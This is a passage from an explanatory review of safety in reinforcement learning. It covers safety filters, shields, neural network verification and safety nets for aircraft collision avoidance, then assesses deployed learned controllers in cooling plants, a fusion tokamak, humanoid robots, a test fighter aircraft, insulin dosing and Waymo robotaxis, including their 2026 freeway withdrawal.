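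This approach is attractive because the backup can be an old controller with a long service record. But Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that filters of this kind intervene only near the safety boundary. A policy that doesn't account for safety keeps steering towards the boundary, the filter keeps correcting it, and the machine jitters. This is especially unwelcome when a person shares the controls. Similarly, a filter widened the glucose swings of some patients in the diabetes experiments described earlier.

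### Where filters break, and the replies

All the figures for the cart depend on how hard it can brake. If a wet floor cuts braking to 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 16/3 = 5.3 m to stop and cannot avoid hitting the wall, even though the filter still computes a margin of 1 m.

The usual way to handle uncertain transition probabilities is to plan for the worst plausible model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give each action a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single one. A policy counts as safe only if it obeys the safety rule with the required probability under the worst case in these sets. They prove that their shield allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. The sets can be estimated from sampled data, with a stated confidence that they contain the true probabilities. Developers then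 don't need to know the probabilities in advance, but they still have to collect samples, and the sets can become outdated if conditions change, for example if a floor gets wet. The growing safe regions described earlier depend on data in a similar way.

A filter also protects only against hazards that appear in its inputs. If a box stands 3 m ahead and the sensors detect only the wall, the calculation above is correct for the wall but doesn't prevent a collision with the box. Designers can treat everything beyond the sensors' view as occupied. A cart that sees 3 m ahead would then have to stay below √(2 × 2 × 3), or about 3.5 m/s. This protects against stationary objects out of view, but not against a glass door that is in view but that the camera fails to detect.

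Sometimes a safety filter has no safe action left. If h is only the distance to the wall, a cart 1 m away and moving toward it at 4 m/s has a positive h but can't stop in time. A valid control barrier function must have at least one permitted action in every safe state, so the formula has to include the stopping distance. A shield avoids this problem by excluding in advance the states from which failure is unavoidable. Separate barriers can still conflict. If a truck follows close behind the cart, braking to avoid the wall can cause a collision with the truck. The designer has to either compute one safe set for both hazards or decide beforehand which collision is worse.

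Cautious assumptions can reduce performance. A filter that always allows for a wet floor makes the cart start braking 5.3 m from the wall even when the floor is dry. According to Yang and colleagues, a policy that doesn't account for its filter tends to behave conservatively, and a filter can restrict exploration so much that a humanoid never finds an efficient way to move. Training behind a filter can also make learning harder because different proposals can have identical results. With ρ at 0.5, the cart does the same thing whether the policy proposes 1 or 3. One remedy is to train the policy to account for the filter, as Yang and colleagues do. Filters don't always reduce performance, however. In an experiment described in an earlier section, policies trained behind a filter matched or beat constrained ones.

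The hardest limit is the number of states, which would reach 10⁴⁸ for a grid covering the four-legged robot discussed earlier. Engineers avoid this problem by applying the safety filter to a simpler model of the robot. To keep a humanoid away from obstacles, Yang and colleagues model it as a disc that moves across the floor at a chosen velocity. The guarantee holds only while the real robot follows that velocity closely, so it doesn't cover a robot that is falling over.

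### Training with a filter and then removing it

Most filters stay in place during operation. Yang and colleagues instead used one in simulated training, so that the policy would learn to propose safe actions by itself. At each training step, the filter corrects the proposed velocity v to the nearest safe one, v_safe, and the robot executes the correction. The policy also receives a safety reward,

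min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where ∇h is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. The first term is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The other terms penalise the distance between the proposal and its correction. With σ = 0.5, for instance, a correction of 0.5 m/s costs 0.63. Because there is only one barrier condition, a short formula gives the corrected velocity, and the program can run thousands of simulated robots without solving an optimisation problem for each.

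The main comparison used a simulated disc that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test layouts.

| What training included | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

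With the filter removed, a policy trained behind it without the safety reward did worse than one that never had a filter, because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Policies trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded in 92.7 per cent of layouts with the filter off, against 91.9 per cent for the safety reward alone. That difference is too small to distinguish with 1,000 layouts, so the safety reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances, typically about a fifth of the top speed, pushed the disc around, succeeding in 91.7 per cent of layouts against 87.6 per cent for the safety reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which would matter far more on hardware than in a simulator.

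Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine with no filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera and steered around them even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed wooden steps 14 cm and 30 cm high without seeing them, relying on sensing in its joints. A policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on the 30 cm steps. The paper gives no success rate for these demonstrations.

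Removing the filter has practical advantages. A runtime filter needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position, which is hard to get from noisy sensors, and it adds work for the onboard computer. A policy that has learned to keep its distance can also slow down early instead of being corrected suddenly by the filter.

The guarantee is lost, however. Yang and colleagues prove that, after k steps of length Δt, the margin of the *filtered* motion is at least

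(1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt),

where h₀ is the starting margin and μ is an error that shrinks faster than the step length. Even this bound eventually dips slightly below zero, and it covers only a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. It does not cover the network's own proposals. In the navigation test, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, so where a failure can injure someone, the results favour training with the filter and also keeping it.

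### Learning safety and performance together

In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed building safety into the value that the policy maximises. Their method comes from reachability analysis, which asks from which states a controller can avoid failure for ever, even against the worst disturbance. The designer supplies a safety margin g, which is negative in failure states. The program learns a safety value S(s, a), roughly the smallest margin the policy will meet after taking action a in state s. It also learns a joint value Q. Leaving out the disturbance, this is

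Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min(r, g) + γ min(r + E[best next Q], S(s, a)).

The second minimum matters most because it caps the value of an action at its safety value. With γ close to 1, an action with a return of 50 but a safety value of 20 counts as about 20. It ranks below an action with a return of 30 and a safety value of 40, which counts as about 30. Lagrangian methods, by contrast, allow enough reward to offset some cost.

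The cap must not bite when the policy is already safe, so the designer multiplies the margin by a factor K. Rao and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and a large enough K, learning converges to the best return that any safe policy can earn. The proof also assumes that learning ends up close enough to a safe solution. The required factor is

K ≥ (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the safety value of the safe policy that comes closest to failure. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K has to be at least 1,010. It grows without limit as δ approaches zero, and very large values can make learning unstable.

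For simulated robots, neural networks replaced the tables of values. Rao and colleagues tested their method on 11 tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, with five training seeds and 300 test episodes per seed. The table below covers four of the tasks, and each cell gives the average return followed by the average cost.

| Task | Joint value | Learned filter with switching | PPO-Lagrangian |
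|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
| Balancing a pole | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| Running with a speed limit | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 |

The joint policy earned much more reward than the filtered one in most tasks, with safety costs that were nearly as low or lower. This is good evidence that adding a filter after training needlessly reduces performance, but weaker evidence that the joint policy is safe. Even 1,500 independent episodes without a violation would only show a failure rate below about 0.2 per cent, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee. The method also needs a well-defined margin and full knowledge of the state, which a robot in a crowded street does not have.

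### What verifying a neural network proves

Engineers can also examine the policy itself. A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, not just the ones someone has tested. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Suppose a tiny network computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Bounding the terms separately shows only that y is at most 2, which does not prove the property. A verification tool then splits the inputs at x = 1, where the second term switches on. Below 1, y equals x, and above 1, y equals x − (x − 1) = 1, so the property holds on both halves. The leading tools use a similar method on thousands of neurons, with straight-line bounds, and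 split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. The number of pieces can grow exponentially.

The standard example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and used dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes, to score every possible advisory in every state. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw table of scores at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after thinning by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained the networks to reproduce the table in less space. The networks make sequential decisions, as reinforcement learning policies do, but they learned by copying a solution computed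 from a known model rather than by trial and error.

Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side. One of the ten usual properties is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first attempts at these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

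A proof of such a property rules out one specific kind of bad advice. It does not show that the network agrees with the table everywhere, or that two aircraft will not collide, which also depends on how the pilots respond and on later advice.

### How large a system the tools can handle

The tools can analyse single decisions by fairly large networks if the set of inputs is small. The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems changed only one pixel. Problems that covered whole regions of a controller's states used smaller networks, such as a controller for taxiing aircraft with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. Problems about whether a controller stays stable or safe throughout a region used networks with between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and at most six state variables.

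The proofs also depend on the correctness of the tools. Kaulen and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported answers from three of the seven tools. One relies on sampling and does not guarantee correct answers, but the other two are meant to be rigorous. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one processor but not on another. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), again compares tools on scale and speed.

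A controller is harder to verify than a classifier because each action changes the next input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating exactly which states a system could reach is generally intractable. Tools instead compute a simpler region, often a box, that is certain to contain those states, and start the next step from that region. If no region touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed. But every box includes some states the system cannot reach, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how this excess compounds from step to step. Eventually the box touches an unsafe state, even if the system never would, and the result is inconclusive.

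*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) shows the state of verification tools as of September 2026. Its program, CLIPPER, follows the network and the physics together over several steps and splits the problem where doing so tightens the bounds most. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 standard problems, in which most of the controllers had between 50 and 500 hidden neurons.

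| Problem | State variables | Steps | Result from CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Steering a car to a target | 4 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Property false, reachable states computed in 15 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No answer |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No answer |

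CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed the reachable states for the four problems whose properties are false. It solved every problem that any of the other tools solved. Progress has been fast. Two older tools of the same family needed about 66 minutes and four and a half hours for the car problem.

The proofs are narrow, though. The cruise control proof covers five seconds of driving. It applies only when the car in front starts 90 to 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the controlled car starts 10 to 11 m along it at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Yang and colleagues' humanoid policy has 896 hidden neurons and acts 50 times a second, so even a proof over 50 steps would cover one second of walking.

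Researchers are trying both to raise this limit and to work around it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward calculation with a backward one, because the most precise forward methods scale poorly. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) verifies a small controller that follows the planned path, rather than the planner itself, whose millions of neurons make direct verification intractable. Like a safety filter, this controller makes it possible to use a network that cannot be verified directly.

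### Safety nets

For ACAS Xu-style networks, Christensen and colleagues avoid the need for a general proof by storing the network's mistakes. A *safety net* combines a neural network with a small table of corrections. Engineers build and use it in four steps:

1. Train the network to reproduce the original table.
2. Run it on every entry of that table and compare the advisories.
3. Store the correct advisory for each entry the network gets wrong.
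4. In flight, look in the stored corrections first, and use the network only if there is no entry.

There is no separate test set, because the network only has to reproduce a finite table. Even an inaccurate network can be part of a correct system, but it needs a larger table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues tried several designs on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, and networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons each worked best.

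| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of all corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The vertical networks give the wrong advisory for 2.23 per cent of about 36 million entries, or roughly 800,000, and any of these errors could send an aircraft towards another. The safety net corrects them all. Both systems fit in a current flight computer and answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while the aircraft needs only one answer a second. Christensen and colleagues argue that this kind of exhaustive checking also meets several of the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning.

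The guarantee holds only at the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest point, and the horizontal table has only 41 bearings, about 9 degrees apart. An earlier version of the idea, from 2021, checked whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable table for the full system would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, more than 20,000 times as many.

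A safety net also guarantees agreement with the original table, so it doesn't correct errors in the model of how aircraft move. It needs a trusted answer for every state. Collision avoidance has a table of these answers because the problem is small enough for dynamic programming, but engineers usually turn to reinforcement learning when no such table exists.

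## Reinforcement learning systems already in use

Learned policies already run cooling plants, keep commercial robots upright and help to drive taxis, although verification tools cannot yet cover most of these policies. Their use in practice provides a more direct test of the 2019 judgement than a benchmark can. But much of the evidence comes from the companies that build or operate the systems, and outsiders can check only part of it.

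### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling is a fairly low-risk first use for a learned policy because temperatures change over minutes and nearly every site already has a conventional controller to fall back on. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and human operators applied them. The operators found this too much work. The next version, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), applied the settings itself.

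Google's control program reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the best action that meets its safety limits. It discards any action whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the program still breaks a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old control rules at any time. Google also restricted the program to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

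Google reported average savings of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent at launch nine months earlier. The company's figure compares the plants with their own past performance, so changes in equipment or workload may explain part of the savings. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics had already faulted Google's 2016 claim of a 40 per cent saving for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

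There is also some doubt about whether Google's program is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source showing that it is more than predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, several of them from Google, describe the core of their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to it. Both programs also improve with data from their own operation. Google's program is probably reinforcement learning, but confirming this would require details from Google.

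The two commercial buildings in the 2022 trial provide better evidence, because Luo and colleagues compared the learned policy with Trane's controller under similar conditions. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The analysis left out the first two hours after each change of controller and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had also tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings of 9 and 13 per cent were measured against a better controller than most buildings have. The policy saved most in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

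Luo and colleagues retrained their policy every day on the live plant. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead learned a policy from the past records of a commercial data centre. It sets the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit, which makes 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Its reward is

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)) − β₃ Σ v − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − ρ_L)).

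Here f is a unit's fan speed, v is its valve opening and L is the temperature of the air leaving the unit. T is the temperature at a sensor in the aisle that supplies cold air to the servers, ρ and ρ_L are temperature limits, and the β values are weights. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10 per cent cuts its power by 27 per cent. Before weighting, the temperature penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above. The policy can therefore reduce its penalty by slowing the warming before the temperature exceeds the limit. Ray and colleagues argued against this kind of fixed penalty, but it worked in this system.

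In 2,000 hours of tests, Zhan and colleagues measured savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violations of the safety limits. If each hour counted as an independent trial, the rule of three would give an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of about one violation every four weeks. Data centre operators would want much stronger assurance. Because they cannot accept violations in a working data centre, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a separate testbed of 22 servers.

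Zhan and colleagues learned from records because they considered server rooms too hard to simulate accurately. The social media company Meta used a simulator based on the physics of its buildings. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that sets only the target airflow, while the building's ordinary system controls the equipment. During training, the simulator starts from real past conditions and runs different actions, and the policy learns to reproduce the best ones. Setting one target for a whole building probably requires a less detailed simulator than setting every unit in a room separately.

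Meta began a data centre pilot in one region in 2021. It claims that the policy cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and that temperatures always stayed within specification. In September 2024 it was extending the policy to its other existing data centres. By contrast, the March 2026 survey still describes the Luo trials as two field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

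### The ordinary software work

Much of the work in the 2022 trial had little to do with learning algorithms. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but had trouble listing every limit in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions alone, which sometimes conflicted and left the program with no permissible action.

Past data caused another problem. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of the recorded actions never varied, and the first models learned to ignore the action and predict energy use from the state alone. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues found the fault with small tests, such as changing the chilled-water target in a model's input by half a degree Fahrenheit and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. They also had to deal with sensors whose readings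 drifted and then jumped after recalibration.

Developers elsewhere report similar work. Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, collected 357 questions about deployment from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They sorted the questions into 31 challenges in 11 categories:

| Category | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Setting up the servers, libraries and other infrastructure | 21.3% |
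| General questions | 20.2% |
| Setting up the environment the policy acts in | 14.0% |
| Processing data | 11.8% |
| Saving and loading the policy | 11.1% |
| Speed and hardware use | 6.2% |
| Communication between components | 5.9% |
| Displaying the environment | 5.6% |
| Exporting the policy to small devices | 2.5% |
| Learning continuously in use | 0.8% |
| Handling requests | 0.6% |

Most of these problems would be familiar from any software project, but the questions were harder to answer than other questions about deep reinforcement learning. The median wait for an accepted answer was 22.6 hours, compared with 8.8 hours for the other questions, and 74 per cent never got an accepted answer, compared with 68 per cent of the others. Routine faults can also be dangerous in a physical system. About 9 per cent of the questions concerned input data of the wrong size or shape, and a controller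 that receives its readings in the wrong order could treat a pressure as a temperature.

None of the 31 challenges concerns safety limits or backup controllers. That may reflect who asks questions on the site, since 136 of the 357 questions were about game engines or web browsers. Haj Yahmed and colleagues also surveyed 21 researchers and practitioners. Four-fifths of them had struggled to set up the environment, while only about four of the 21 had dealt with continuous learning. Some respondents added challenges missing from the list, including the gap between training and real conditions and the difficulty of explaining it to colleagues from other fields.

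### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnets to keep plasma, an extremely hot gas, away from its walls. Its operators have only milliseconds to correct a mistake, compared with minutes in a cooling plant. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reported in *Nature* that a learned policy had controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

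Degrave and colleagues trained a policy entirely in a simulator to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion device, and then ran it on the real machine without further training. The policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. The policy then held the plasma in a range of shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

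The simulator was less reliable in some conditions, so Degrave and colleagues designed the rewards and the rules for ending an episode to keep the policy away from those conditions. This reduces the risk that the policy will learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

The policy had full control of the plasma's shape and position, but only for the few seconds that a TCV experiment lasts. If it loses control, the plasma touches the wall and the experiment ends. A small research machine can withstand this, but the same event could seriously damage a much larger one.

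Later work made the method more practical. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues reported that they had controlled the plasma's shape up to 65 per cent more accurately on TCV and cut the training time for new tasks by at least a factor of three. In 2024, Seo and colleagues used a learned policy at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to steer the plasma away from an instability that can end an experiment. Their program predicted the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a larger tokamak called SPARC. The published results all come from experiments on research machines.

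### Walking robots

Companies already sell walking robots that use reinforcement learning. In 2024, Boston Dynamics announced that the walking software of Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, included a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy only chooses settings for a conventional controller, which plans the robot's steps using a model of its body.

The robot maker Figure gave a neural network more direct control. Its *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking policy trained in simulation on thousands of robots with different physical properties, a technique called domain randomisation. The simulated robots also tripped, slipped and were shoved. Figure rewarded the policy partly for imitating recorded human walking, because reinforcement learning alone can settle on an effective but unnatural gait.

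Figure then ran the policy on real robots without further training. A conventional lower-level controller adjusts the force of each joint about a thousand times a second to correct for errors in how the motors were simulated. The company showed ten of its Figure 02 robots walking with the same network, and claims that this makes the method suitable for a large commercial fleet.

The demonstration is good evidence that one policy can cope with small differences between robots. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because Figure gives no rate of falls or injuries. A fall in an empty laboratory mainly damages the robot, but a heavy humanoid could injure someone standing beside it.

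### A fighter aircraft with pilots on board

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. From December 2022 to September 2023, the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA used it to test learned agents for air combat. The programme had begun in simulation, where an agent trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a 2020 contest.

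In 2023, agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. The agents controlled the X-62A's manoeuvres, but pilots on board could switch them off. According to DARPA, the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say which side won.

The X-62A programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Even if the software had stayed the same and no flight had needed an intervention, 21 flights would only show that fewer than about 13 per cent of flights need an intervention. The frequent software changes weaken the evidence further. The X-62A is a test aircraft, and these results do not support flying an agent without a pilot who can take over.

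### A small trial of insulin dosing

The evidence for the sepsis policy came from past records and written cases. At least one learned dosing policy has also been tested in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of treatment. Wang and colleagues described this policy, which recommends insulin doses for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It learned from patients' records and from a model of how patients respond to insulin, which was fitted to those records.

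Wang and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning policy for controlling blood glucose on 16 hospital patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had an episode of severe low blood glucose. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from being in hospital. It shows that hospitals can test such a policy on patients under supervision, but it was too small to show that the policy is safe, because no severe episodes in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 per cent.

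### What part reinforcement learning plays in robotaxis

Robotaxis are the largest safety-critical use of systems trained partly by reinforcement learning. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, is the leading American operator. Waymo's publications show that it uses reinforcement learning, but not how much the method contributes.

In 2022, Lu and colleagues at Waymo published a study of driving policies that learned from more than 100,000 miles of human driving. A policy that only imitated people did well in ordinary situations but had trouble in dangerous ones that were rare in the human data. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward for safe driving cut failures in the hardest scenarios by more than 38 per cent. The study was done in simulation and does not show what runs in Waymo's cars.

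Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is more direct about the product. It describes training in five steps:

1. A large driving model learns from recorded driving.
2. The model drives in a simulator, where reinforcement learning rewards or penalises its actions. A separate model, the Critic, supplies some of the feedback.
3. Engineers train a smaller model to imitate the large one, so that it can run on the car's computer.
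4. The Critic looks for poor driving in the records of the real fleet, and Waymo creates better versions of those situations as new training data.
5. Waymo tests the new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety review.

Reinforcement learning is one of several methods that influence how the cars drive, along with imitation and data from the fleet. Exploration happens in the simulator, and the policy on the road appears not to change between releases.

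The car does all the driving, so the policy controls far more than one that sets an airflow target. A second system checks every planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this system a "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. Unlike the simple safety filters described earlier, this checker uses AI, including reinforcement learning techniques, which may help it judge complicated traffic but also makes it harder to verify.

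The method also depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Waymo (2026) says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo claims the highest realism to date on its internal benchmarks. Waabi, a competitor, claims a realism score of 99.7 per cent from a test that compares the same driving in simulation and on the road. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated tests. A simulator with a high average score could still be inaccurate in the rare situations that cause crashes.

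### Mileage and crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
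| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. For three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the method used earlier for road deaths gives a true rate below about 7.8 / 271.3 = 0.029 per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. That is about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. The mileage is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because drivers at the 2013 national rate would cause only about three deaths over this distance. The calculation also pools many versions of the software, and the current version drove only some of these miles.

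These figures come from Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the work behind them. US rules require the company to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it publishes the identifying numbers of the crash reports it used. Quartz (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of 220 million miles passed peer review.

A fair comparison with human drivers is still difficult. Police records miss many human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in the one for serious injuries, so the serious-injury figure probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's cars also drive only on roads the company has mapped. The results vary by type of crash, with injury crashes at intersections 96 per cent below the benchmark but rear-end crashes only 48 per cent below it.

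The most important restriction is that the human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the record provides strong evidence about the cars' safety on city streets but little about their safety on faster roads.

### The withdrawal from freeways

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). California stopped its freeway rides on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

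Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after some drove past closed ramps into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. California's regulator acted in November because cars kept entering construction sites despite corrective measures. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway service everywhere. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

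Two more recalls followed within days, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. In August, Waymo had used police hand signals as an example of what its newer vision-language models help the car understand.

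In 2025, Waymo updated its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also covers the inquiry. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents came after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

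The public reports do not attribute these failures to reinforcement learning. The car may have failed to detect a closure, misinterpreted it or planned badly around it. The backstop can reject a path into a closed lane only if the car's software has identified the lane as closed.

The failures also barely affect the crash record, because a car that enters an empty construction site without hitting anyone adds no injuries to the count. A fleet can therefore have both a low injury rate and a serious fault. Waymo still serves city streets and plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume in California, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

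### Do the successful systems share the same conditions?

The successful systems may have succeeded because engineers chose favourable problems, where they had a good simulator, where failures were slow or easy to recover from, where the policy had limited authority, or where there was a reliable backup. The table compares eight of the systems on these four conditions.

| System | Trained in a simulator? | Slow or recoverable failures? | Limited authority? | Backup | Last reported status |
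|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | No, learned from operating data | Yes | Yes, narrow range | Local checks, old rules, operators | In several data centres, 2018 |
| Luo's two buildings | No, retrained daily | Yes | Yes, targets and switches | Building system, old controller | Field trials only, 2026 |
| Meta data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes, one target | Building system | Rollout under way, 2024 |
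| TCV tokamak | Yes | Fast, but recoverable | No, all shaping coils | End of the experiment | Research |
| Figure 02 humanoid | Yes | Depends on who is nearby | No, whole gait | None described | Company demonstration, 2025 |
| X-62A aircraft | Yes | No | No, all manoeuvres | Pilots on board | Flight tests, 2023 |
| Insulin dosing | Partly, with a patient model | Usually, over hours | Yes, recommendations | Hospital staff | One trial of 16 patients, 2023 |
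| Waymo robotaxis | Yes, along with road data | No | No, all driving | Automatic path checker | City streets only, November 2026 |

Limited authority is not essential, since the robotaxis have the most extensive safety record and do all their own driving. A good simulator is not essential either, because two of the cooling systems worked without one. But the two conditions on time and training appear to substitute for each other. Where a mistake could do harm within seconds, engineers trained the policy in a simulator and kept it fixed while it ran. The only policies that learned from their own operation controlled cooling, where a bad setting takes minutes to cause problems and the old controller can take over.

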